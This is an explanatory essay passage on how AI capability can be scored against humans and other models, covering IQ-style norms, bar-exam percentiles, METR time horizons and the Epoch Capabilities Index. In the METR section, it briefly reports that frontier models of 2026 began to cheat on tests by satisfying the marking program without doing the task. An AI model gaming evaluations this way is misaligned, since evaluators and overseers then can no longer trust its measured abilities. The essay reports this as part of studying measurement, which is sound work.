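One check is which questions a system misses. A person who solves 25 of 35 puzzles usually misses the harder ones. If a system also solves 25 but fails several that almost everyone gets right, the human norm table will give both the same IQ even though their scores reflect different abilities.

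*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a more careful comparison. It divides thinking into ten faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition. Testers would measure each faculty with several kinds of task that the systems have not seen, and give the same tasks, instructions and tools to a large sample of people. They would then report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. This profile would show if a system is excellent at reasoning but poor at learning, which a single IQ could hide.

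Even "people in general" needs a definition. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, because many real tasks depend on education. This sample excludes children and less educated adults, so a system would get a lower percentile than it would against everyone. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the "well-educated adult" as its standard and scores systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means matching such an adult in every area. Performance above that level does not raise the score.

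### People with a particular skill

A percentile among all adults is a poor measure of skill at work that few adults can do. If one adult in 100 can read medical scans, and all of them do it better than everyone else, a system that matches the median of that group outperforms 99.5% of adults. Its deviation score would be 139, even though half of the people who can read scans do it better.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) compares AI systems with skilled adults. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists the levels, a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system at least the 90th, and a "virtuoso" system at least the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms every skilled adult.

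Testers then have to decide who counts as skilled, and an early claim about GPT-4 depended heavily on the answer. In 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers must pass to practise. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez pointed out that this percentile seemed to come from people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. Martínez kept GPT-4's score and changed the comparison group:

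| Comparison group | GPT-4's approximate percentile |
|---|---|
| February test-takers | 90th |
| July test-takers | 68th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd |
| People who passed | 48th |

On a deviation scale, the same answers would score 119 against the first group and 99 against the last. All four percentiles are correct. The last row is the relevant one for a client who wants to know how GPT-4 compared with qualified lawyers, though it covers only exam performance.

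### Above the best person

Mathematics contests allow AI systems to be compared with people of very rare ability. *What AI scores while we can still keep score*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counts how many Americans reach each level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, and converts each level's rarity to an IQ using the normal curve. Six Americans a year make the national team. With about 4.1 million people born each year, that is one in 680,000, or a "Math IQ" of 170. Roughly one American every two years gets a perfect score, which is one in eight million, or a Math IQ of 177. In July 2026 two AI systems, from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu, got perfect scores, so the essay gives them a Math IQ of at least 177.

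This calculation counts everyone who never entered the contest as someone who would have failed. Most Americans never train for it, and the team would have six places even if a thousand people deserved one. The count measures how rare the achievement is, which may be very different from how rare the ability is. Even a large difference between the two would look small on the IQ scale. If ten times as many people could have got a perfect score with the right training, the IQ would fall only from 177 to 171.

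The essay acknowledges that the method also stops working once no person can match the machine. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis gives the example of chess, where the best programs now never lose to a human. Many weaker programs also beat every human player. All of them outperform 100% of people, so they have the same percentile, even if one beats another every time.

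The deviation formula makes matters worse, because a system that beats 100% of the norm group has no finite score. Testers can get round this by counting the system as the top member of the group and using the convention that gave the best of 200 nine-year-olds an IQ of 142. The result then depends on how many people they tested:

| People in the norm group, all outperformed | Deviation score |
|---|---|
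| 1,000 | 149 |
| 1,000,000 | 173 |
| Everyone alive (about 8.2 billion) | 197 |

A much stronger system would get the same scores. Burnell and colleagues met a related difficulty when they considered requiring a system to match the best person in their sample on every faculty. One more volunteer could raise the maximum, so its uncertainty is hard to estimate. They also warn that even a large, representative sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability.

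Testers could still extend the normal curve and give the stronger system a score of 200 or 250. An IQ of 160 describes how rare a child's performance is among real people, because a large enough search should find others who do as well. An IQ of 200 means one person in about 76 billion, which is more than nine times the number of people alive. If nobody can do what the system does, its score doesn't describe a position among real people and depends only on the shape of the curve.

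### Other AI systems

AI systems can be compared with one another no matter how far ahead of people they are. But Dowe and Hernández-Orallo thought such comparisons were hopeless as a basis for norms. They called the idea of an "average" machine ridiculous, because machines do not form a population in the way that people do. Programmers can make a machine behave in almost any way, including failing easy questions and passing hard ones.

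Today's AI systems are less varied than that, since most of the leading ones are language models trained by similar methods. The larger problem is that the systems available for testing are the ones that companies chose to build, name and release. A psychologist who wants a norm group, by contrast, can draw a random sample of nine-year-olds, who exist whether or not anyone tests them.

Between October 7 and November 20, 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* gained 13 entries. Three were from Google's Gemini 4 family, two were from the Inkling 2 family, and one covered two versions of GPT-6.2. Epoch AI's database also has separate entries for GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5 mini. Models in the same family share much of their design and often their training data, so ten versions of one model provide much less information about AI in general than ten models from different companies. Adding related models also changes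 the ranks of other systems. Suppose a system is better than 50 of the 100 others on a list. If a company adds 25 cheap variants that are all worse, the system is better than 75 of 125, and its deviation score rises from 100 to 104.

Nine of the 13 entries have a score on ARC-AGI-3. Four are between 97% and 100%, and the other five are below 6%. (Part of the gap may come from the test conditions, since GPT-6.2's 100% is from the adapted setup.) Converting the ranks of these nine to deviation scores has strange results:

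| System | ARC-AGI-3 | Deviation score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | 104 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.81% | 100 |
| Muse Spark Open | 0.42% | 85 |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 0.17% | 76 |

The gap of almost 92 percentage points between the first two systems becomes four IQ points, while the gap of a quarter of a percentage point between the last two becomes nine. The middle system of nine gets 100 and the next one up gets 104, however far apart their scores are. A norm group of several thousand people has few gaps that wide, so psychologists lose much less information when they convert scores to ranks.

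Ranks depend on release schedules too. Lewis imagines that every other company gives up while Anthropic has one far better model in reserve. If Anthropic releases it on January 1, 2027, the top rank advances by one place in about six months, and progress seems to have slowed. If Anthropic instead releases 100 small upgrades on the way to the same model by the same date, the ranking shows an unprecedented burst of progress.

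The effect on older systems is just as odd, because their scores fall when better systems are released, even though their answers haven't changed. Suppose the best of 100 systems has a deviation score of 139. After Anthropic releases a better one, the old system ranks second of 101 and its score falls to 133. After 100 such upgrades, it ranks 101st of 200 and its score is 100.

Testers could reduce these distortions by admitting one flagship model per company per year, or by giving each family of models the same total weight. Both rules are arbitrary, but they would prevent a company from moving the norms by releasing more variants. Testers could also freeze the norm group, for example at the flagship models of 2025, but later systems would soon beat every member of it and, like the chess programs, would all have the same percentile.

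Dowe and Hernández-Orallo preferred not to use a comparison population. In the 1990s Hernández-Orallo had helped to design a test of number and letter series in which a question's difficulty was roughly the number of instructions in the shortest computer program that generates the series. Testers can calculate this without trying the questions on anyone. People's scores agreed closely with their scores on some IQ tests, but the 960-line program scored slightly better than people on this test too. A mathematical definition of difficulty removes the need for a norm group, but it does not guarantee that the questions measure intelligence.

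### What could "age" mean for an AI system?

IQ norms hold age constant, and an AI norm group would need to hold something similar constant to show whether a system is advanced for its stage. Age works well for children because it is easy to establish, increases at the same rate for everyone, and cannot be chosen. No property of an AI system has all these advantages.

Release date is the easiest characteristic to find for grouping AI systems, and it tracks ability fairly well at the frontier. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 Code, from June 2026, both score about 150. But GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 161 by June 2026, so a score of 150 was much less impressive for a new model. Lee reports in *GPT-6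 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the autumn's leader, GPT-6 Astra, scored 166.

But a release date shows when a company chose to publish a model, which can be months after it finished training. Companies also release small, cheap models alongside large ones, so systems released at the same time can have had very different resources. And they keep updating systems already in use. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) points out that such updates can make an estimate of ability out of date by the time someone reports it.

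Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is a closer equivalent to a child's age, because more of it usually produces a more capable system. But companies often keep the figure secret. Training methods also improve, so the same compute produces a more capable system in a later year, and testers might need to match systems on both compute and date. A small model trained on a large model's answers is also hard to place, because its own training compute doesn't include what was used to train the large model.

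Model generation is the weakest candidate because companies choose their own version numbers. OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 in April 2026 to GPT-6.2 in November, but that step need not be the same size as the step between any other two versions, whether from OpenAI or another company.

### A score of 100 every year

Suppose testers group AI systems by release year. They give each year's new systems the same 1,000 tasks and measure how many standard deviations each system scores above or below that year's average. In the invented figures below, the standard deviation is always 100 tasks. Company A releases an average new model each year, while company B keeps selling the model it released in the second year.

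| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tasks solved by new systems | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| Tasks solved by A's new model | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| Cohort score of A's new model | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Score of B's model against that year's systems | 130 | 100 | 55 |

A's models go from solving a fifth of the tasks to solving more than two thirds, yet each scores 100. B's model always solves 400 tasks, but its score depends on which year's systems it is compared with. It would have been outstanding among the systems of year 1 and is far below average among those of year 3.

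IQ publishers deliberately remove progress from their scores in the same way. When they re-norm a test, they give it to a new sample and set that sample's average to 100, so the Flynn effect disappears from the scores. Psychologists can still detect it by giving the same people an old and a new edition. Human norms take about ten years to become three points too generous. In the invented cohort, the average rises by two standard deviations, or 30 points, between years 1 and 2, so its norms would be three points too generous after about five weeks.

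Human norms avoid this problem as long as people can still match the systems. OpenAI's offline score on Tracking AI rose from 116 to 136 in 15 months because the models were compared with people. If Lott had compared each model with other new models, the scores might not have shown a rise.

### Questions that a cohort score can answer

A cohort score is still useful for judging how well a system performs relative to its cohort. Suppose systems trained with a certain amount of compute solve 60% of a test on average, and those trained with ten times as much solve 82%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points in both groups. A model from the first group that solves 70% has a cohort score of 130, while one from the second group that solves 80% has a score of 94. The second model can do more, just as an adult with an IQ of 94 can do more than a six-year-old with an IQ of 130. But the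 first model performs unusually well for the compute used to train it, and competitors would want to know how its developers achieved that.

Buyers could likewise compare systems of similar price, since companies publish their prices. VentureBeat reports that on AI IQ's scale, GPT-5.5 scored about 136 at an effective cost of more than $30 per task, while the small open model GPT-oss-20b scored about 107 at about $0.20. Someone who has to sort a million documents should compare the small model with others that cost about as much.

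A cohort score could also show whether one company is pulling ahead of its rivals, or whether open models are catching up with closed ones released in the same quarter. But it is a poor guide to what a system can do. If a safety law covered only models with a cohort score above 130, it would apply to roughly the top 2% of each year's releases. A model that could help someone design a dangerous virus would be exempt if most of its peers could do the same.

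## Can an AI system be scored in human units, as children were by mental age?

A child's mental age, unlike a cohort score, rose as the child learned, no matter how the rest of the class did. AI researchers have built scores with the same property, first from people's video game results and later from the time people need to finish a task.

### Scores as a percentage of human play

In 2015 the AI company DeepMind published results for DQN, a program that learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600 console. Points in one game aren't worth the same as points in another, so the researchers rescaled them:

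human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) ÷ (human − random)

Here "agent" is the program's score, "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random, and "human" is the score of a professional games tester. In Breakout, random play scored 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2, so DQN's human-normalised score was 1,327%.

The scale had no upper limit, but its unit was the gap between one tester's score and the score from random play, and in some games that gap was tiny. In Video Pinball the tester got 17,298 points and random play got 16,257, so DQN's 42,684 points counted as 2,539%. This game raised the average over all 49 games by 52 percentage points, about as much as human-level play in 25 other games would have.

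Researchers began to report the median score across games instead, or to cap each game at 100% so that a huge score in one could not offset failures in others. The cap created a new ceiling, and DeepMind's Agent57 reached it in 2020 by beating the human baseline in all 57 games then in common use. Other researchers compared systems with human world records instead of the tester's scores. Measured against the Breakout record of 864 points, DQN's score drops from 1,327% to 46%.

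### Timing people at work

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon, a unit that applies to very different tasks. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

METR measures how long a task is by paying people to do it and timing them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026)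 report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's value instead.

The AI system attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (log h − log t)))

P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and a is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula from item response theory, with log h as ability and log t as difficulty. But METR fixes the difficulty in advance from human times and then applies it to machines, rather than estimating it from the test-takers' answers.

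Suppose a system passes 80% of the 15-minute tasks and 20% of the 4-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The natural logarithm of the odds falls from 1.39 to −1.39, a drop of 2.77. The long tasks are 16 times as long as the short ones, and the natural logarithm of 16 is also 2.77, so the slope a is 1. The curve crosses 50% halfway between the two lengths on the logarithmic scale, at √(15 × 240) = 60 minutes. The system's 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

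These figures are close to those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model in early 2025. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives its time horizons as 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%.

METR's curve is a convenient choice, and other shapes are possible. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which covers a website of mathematical programming puzzles, also fitted a curve in which every extra hour of human time cuts the chance of success by the same factor, like radioactive decay. The two curves ranked the models in much the same way. For a system with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 1, they predict:

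| Human time for the task | Success on METR's curve | Success on the decay curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 0.4% |

The curves hardly differ for tasks shorter than the horizon, but they diverge for longer ones. They give very different estimates of how often a system might succeed at a task eight times as long as its horizon.

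The 50% is an average across tasks of a given length, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon also measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the system works. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

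### Where the comparison with mental age fails

The time horizon has much of the appeal of mental age. It is measured in a familiar unit, hours rather than years, and it rises as systems improve. On METR's scale, GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, OpenAI's o3 about two hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 about twelve hours.

A mental age of nine compares a child with real nine-year-olds, who perform at that level on average. No group of people performs at a "two-hour level", because the same programmer can do one task in ten minutes, needs two hours for another and may spend a month on a third. Hours measure the difficulty of the task, so a twelve-hour horizon doesn't place an AI system at any stage of human development. An AI system also has no actual age to divide by, so a ratio IQ can't be calculated for it.

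METR's researchers note that they could, in theory, measure the time horizon of a person or group. This would be closer to what Binet did, because testers could then identify which people a system performs like.

A horizon also depends on whose work is timed. METR's contractors start with no knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who has worked on the same program for years might need twenty minutes. METR warns that its times therefore probably overestimate how long an expert needs in a normal job, and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a system can take over a professional's working day.

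The tasks are also cleaner than most work, with full instructions and a result that a program can check. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so no single horizon applies to everything a system does.

### When the long tasks run out

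Many people use the time horizon to predict AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the time horizon the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Such forecasts rely most on the newest and strongest systems, whose horizons METR has found hardest to measure.

Early in 2026 METR released version 1.1 of its test, with 228 tasks. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the other 26 times were estimates. No task was longer than 30 hours.

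Claude Opus 4.6 scored 11 hours 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice as long as any task on the test. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the specific number literally and pointed out that the test was nearly saturated.

In March 2026 Alexander Barry examined for METR how much the result depended on choices in the analysis:

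| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Rough correction for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, giving the model credit for more easy tasks lowers its score, which looks absurd. This happens because the model occasionally failed tasks that take people a few minutes or less. A steep curve would make such failures almost impossible, so the fitting procedure produces a shallower one, which falls to 50% at a longer task length. Suppose a system passes 70% of the 4-hour tasks. The curve through that point crosses 50% at 11.5 hours if its slope is 0.8, and at 9.3 hours if its slope is 1. If METR had plenty of tasks between 10 and 50 hours long, the results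 on those tasks would determine the horizon, and failures on easy tasks would hardly affect it.

The third row leaves out the 34 tasks that METR has published. Nearly all of the drop comes from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks, and Barry thought the high scores seemed legitimate. A few tasks can change the result this much because there are so few long tasks.

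The corrections for human times are the least certain. Barry estimated that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are therefore more likely to be too long than too short, for the same reason that children with extreme IQs tend to score closer to average on a second test. Barry could only guess at the size of this effect, by adding more noise to the data and extrapolating backwards.

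METR also has to watch for cheating, because a system may satisfy the marking program without doing the task. METR flags suspicious attempts automatically and has people review them. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes how the strongest models of 2026 began either to exceed the test's range or to cheat on it.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, reporting a horizon of "at least 16 hours" with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Reporting a lower limit is more honest than extrapolating, as Terman did with mental ages. METR can also fix the problem more easily than Terman could, because it can add work that takes a person 40 or 100 hours to the test, while Terman had no older age group that outscored adults.

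### Harder tasks in November 2026

METR scored AI systems in human units in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that these horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

The new figure is hard to compare with earlier forecasts because a horizon is always relative to a set of tasks, and METR has changed the set. In January 2026 Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. By March Cotra thought this much too low and, in the forum version of the same post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, guessed over 100 hours on software tasks like those in METR's suite. But Cotra doubted that METR could build tasks hard enough to measure such a horizon. A horizon of 27 hours on the new tasks therefore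 doesn't refute the March guess.

A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase in a year. If the trend continues, the best public models will have a horizon of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027. Fifty tasks of that length, with two specialists attempting each, would take 27,000 hours and cost $5.4 million at $200 an hour, compared with $640,000 for the 32-hour tasks in the earlier example. In the time one specialist took to complete a single task, the horizon would grow by about a third.

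Kinniment and colleagues write that capabilities are getting harder to measure, only partly because of cost. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. An optimisation task, such as making a program run faster, has no fixed end, but once systems beat every human result, those results can't be used to tell one strong system from another. Much of what remains difficult in research is judgment, which a program can't score.

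METR therefore added tasks that people have to assess. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks as well. But a task without a clear pass or fail doesn't fit METR's curve, which needs a success rate at each task length.

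In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, also from November, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above an earlier one on tasks with checkable results. It based this judgment primarily on information from Anthropic and the model's strong performance on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, rather than on a time horizon. The judgment is a useful indication of the model's level, but it does not express that level in hours.

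### Does human time measure difficulty for AI?

METR's formula assumes that difficulty for AI systems rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete a task. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption with METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 AI systems. They estimated the relationship from the data, requiring only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer.

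For most task lengths the relation was close to METR's straight line, but between about 2 and 30 minutes it was nearly flat. A task that takes a person 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for AI systems than one that takes 3 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian checked their curve by predicting results on groups of tasks they had left out of the fitting. It was more accurate than a version of METR's method on all twelve of their measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch gives little reason to revise Claude Opus 4.6's twelve-hour horizon. The next set of tasks still calls for care, because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps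 rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours, and METR's formula would not reveal another flat stretch.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated the systems' abilities on an item response scale without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's horizons may therefore be good estimates of ability on this test but less reliable as measurements in minutes, at least for the older systems.

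The link between human time and an AI system's success can be much weaker outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time predicted success poorly in video understanding, and a study that found something similar for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If a system fails five-minute tasks about as often as five-hour ones, a curve of success against human time can still cross 50%, but the crossing point means very little.

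METR accepts much of this criticism. Barry calls human time a very imperfect proxy for difficulty and thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of formula. Most of the reasonable alternatives he tried lowered recent 50% horizons but left them within METR's wide confidence intervals.

### The trend is sturdier than the numbers

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to include the uncertainty in human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

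If METR's contractors were all twice as slow as they should have been, measured horizons of 2, 4 and 8 hours would really be 1, 2 and 4 hours, which double at the same rate. Only an error that varies with task length can change the trend. ErnestScribbler describes one that the public data cannot rule out. If METR gave the harder tasks to its best people, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and horizons have been growing even faster than METR reports.

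A different choice of tasks can also change the trend. When METR moved to version 1.1, its estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024. The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days. All of these are well below the seven months that METR found for 2019 to 2025, so the evidence for rapid growth is strong, but the estimates vary too much to predict a horizon to the nearest month.

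In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects to using such trends to forecast real work. Naam compares horizons at 80% success that OpenAI and Google observed in their own companies with horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

Naam's comparison is a strong reason not to treat a 27-hour horizon as three days of an employee's work. But it doesn't show that METR's measurements are wrong, because it uses extrapolated horizons and a different kind of task.

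### Tasks that no human can finish

METR needs at least one person to finish a task before it can calculate a geometric mean of completion times. If nobody does, a researcher estimates how long the task would take, sometimes with an expert's help. This is reasonable when the right specialist could clearly do the job in a week and METR didn't hire one. The estimate becomes less trustworthy as the number of people who could do the task shrinks.

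Ignoring failed attempts can make a task's human time too short, even when some people succeed. Suppose four people try a task, two finish in two hours, and the other two give up after eight. METR averages only the successful times, so the task counts as two hours long, although a typical member of the group would probably take much longer. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises AI systems' horizons by 28% to 47%. Barry's correction for errors in the human times lowers them by a similar amount, and nobody has yet combined the two corrections.

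Some tasks have no measured human time because no person has completed them. Mathematicians searched for a Hadamard matrix of order 668 for decades without finding one, which gives only a lower bound on the time people needed. Now that one has been found, nobody can know how long people would have taken without AI. Beating the best chess programs has no human time at all, because no person can do it, however many years they practise.

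A task of a thousand years would have a meaning if testers counted the combined working hours of a team. But METR wants tasks that can't easily be divided, and doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Large projects can be partly divided, but a hundred people rarely do in one year what ten people do in ten, so the human time would depend on the size of the team. For a single person, a horizon of a thousand years would be like the mental age of 24 that a sixteen-year-old needs for a ratio IQ of 150, a number that the formula can produce but that doesn't describe any real person.

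At that point testers can still report a lower limit, as METR did with its 16 hours, or they can drop the hours and keep the underlying ability estimates. They can estimate a task's difficulty on an item response scale even if no person can do it, as long as some AI systems pass it and others fail.

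## Can several benchmarks be joined into one scale that outlasts each of them?

Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index by putting whole benchmarks on an item response scale, which lets people compare two models that never took the same test. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls it "saturation-proof". The index can outlast any single benchmark, but only if somebody keeps adding harder ones.

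### Fitting models and benchmarks together

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They use the formula from item response theory but treat each benchmark as if it were one question:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The joint scale gives each model a capability index and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty: ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, and the coding test WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08. When a model's index goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near that level better, but WeirdML remains useful over a wider range.

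A computer program estimates all these values together to best reproduce the observed scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out release dates and training compute, so the method doesn't assume that newer or larger models are better.

The predicted scores depend only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy benchmark, to 0, and GPT-5 came out at 2.65. Epoch AI later rescaled the index to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

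### Two strong models and a middling one

Suppose models A and B both score 98% on an easy benchmark. On a harder one, A scores 80% and B scores 50%. A third model, M, scores 80% on the easy benchmark and 10% on the harder one. To keep the arithmetic simple, let both benchmarks have a slope of 1 and let the easy one have a difficulty of 0.

M scored 80% on the easy benchmark, which is odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.4, so M is 1.4 units above that benchmark. M scored 10% on the hard benchmark, which is odds of 1 to 9, so M is 2.2 units below that one. The hard benchmark's difficulty is therefore 1.4 + 2.2 = 3.6. B scored 50% on it, so B's capability is also 3.6. A is 1.4 units higher, at 5.0.

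| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 80% | 5.0 |
| B | 98% | 50% | 3.6 |
| M | 80% | 10% | 1.4 |

At these capabilities, the formula predicts 99% for A and 97% for B on the easy benchmark, close to the 98% that both got. The full method would adjust all the values slightly to fit the six scores as well as possible. An old model tested only on the easy benchmark and a new one tested only on the hard benchmark are now on the same scale.

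M is a good link because neither of its scores is extreme. GPT-5 mini is a real model with similar results, listed by Epoch AI as scoring 78% on a set of mock math competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath. A much weaker model would be a poor link. The formula would put it 4.6 units below the hard benchmark if it scored 1% there, but 3.9 units below if it scored 2%. That difference of one percentage point would shift the hard benchmark, A and B by 0.7 units, although the gap between A and B would stay the same.

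### What the index has found

Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points a year on the present scale. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is four to five months of progress at that rate. The fitted values accounted for 81% of the variation in individual scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

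The order at the top changes often. When GPT-6 Astra took the lead with 166, Lee listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place, with Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon tied at 166. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it.

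Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave them and four other models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. A high index means that a model does well on benchmarks, which leave out much of what an employee does.

Differences of a point or two at the top mean little. Epoch AI published these values with 90% intervals in September 2026:

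| Model | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| StableLM 7B (2023) | 54 | 33 to 72 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 121 to 130 |
| GPT-5.1 (2025) | 150 | 149 to 151 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (2026) | 162 | 159 to 165 |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 162 | 159 to 166 |

The interval for Claude Fable 5 is more than six points wide, equivalent to over five months of progress at the recent rate. GPT-5.1's score seems far more certain, partly because it is close to that of GPT-5, which Epoch AI fixes at exactly 150. The published intervals describe a model's position relative to the two models with fixed scores, whose intervals have no width.

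### Near the maximum on every benchmark

What would the index be for a model that scored 98% or more on everything it took? Solving the formula for capability gives a different answer for each benchmark:

| Score | Index implied by ARC-AGI | Index implied by WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 156 | 173 |
| 98% | 164 | 194 |
| 99% | 167 | 203 |
| 99.9% | 178 | 232 |
| 100% | no finite value | no finite value |

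A single faulty question could make the difference between scoring 98% and 99%, and that difference is worth three points on the index for one benchmark and nine for the other.

Epoch AI's statistical method can't use a score of exactly 100%, so the program changes it to 99.9%. If the program used 99.99% instead, the index implied by a perfect score on ARC-AGI would rise from 178 to 189, with no change in the model's answers. The full method also allows for noise in the scores, so it would not give exactly these figures, but the scores would still provide almost no evidence of how far above the benchmarks the model was.

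Epoch AI avoids the problem by giving a model an index only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, after adjustments for things like guessing. A model that scored 98% on twenty benchmarks would get no index until it scored within that range on four harder ones. The rule is sensible, but it means a leading model's index can depend heavily on a few hard benchmarks, since the others provide little more than a lower limit on its ability.

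Epoch AI notes that the index has no maximum, but a leading model's value is only as reliable as the estimated difficulty of those few benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones, because hardly any models had done well on them yet.

### What happens when schools do this

Schools use vertical scaling to join tests for different ages into one scale. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis calls it the closest human equivalent of the index and warns that its results depend on the method. The gap between strong and weak pupils widens with age under one method but shrinks under another, and little evidence shows which is right.

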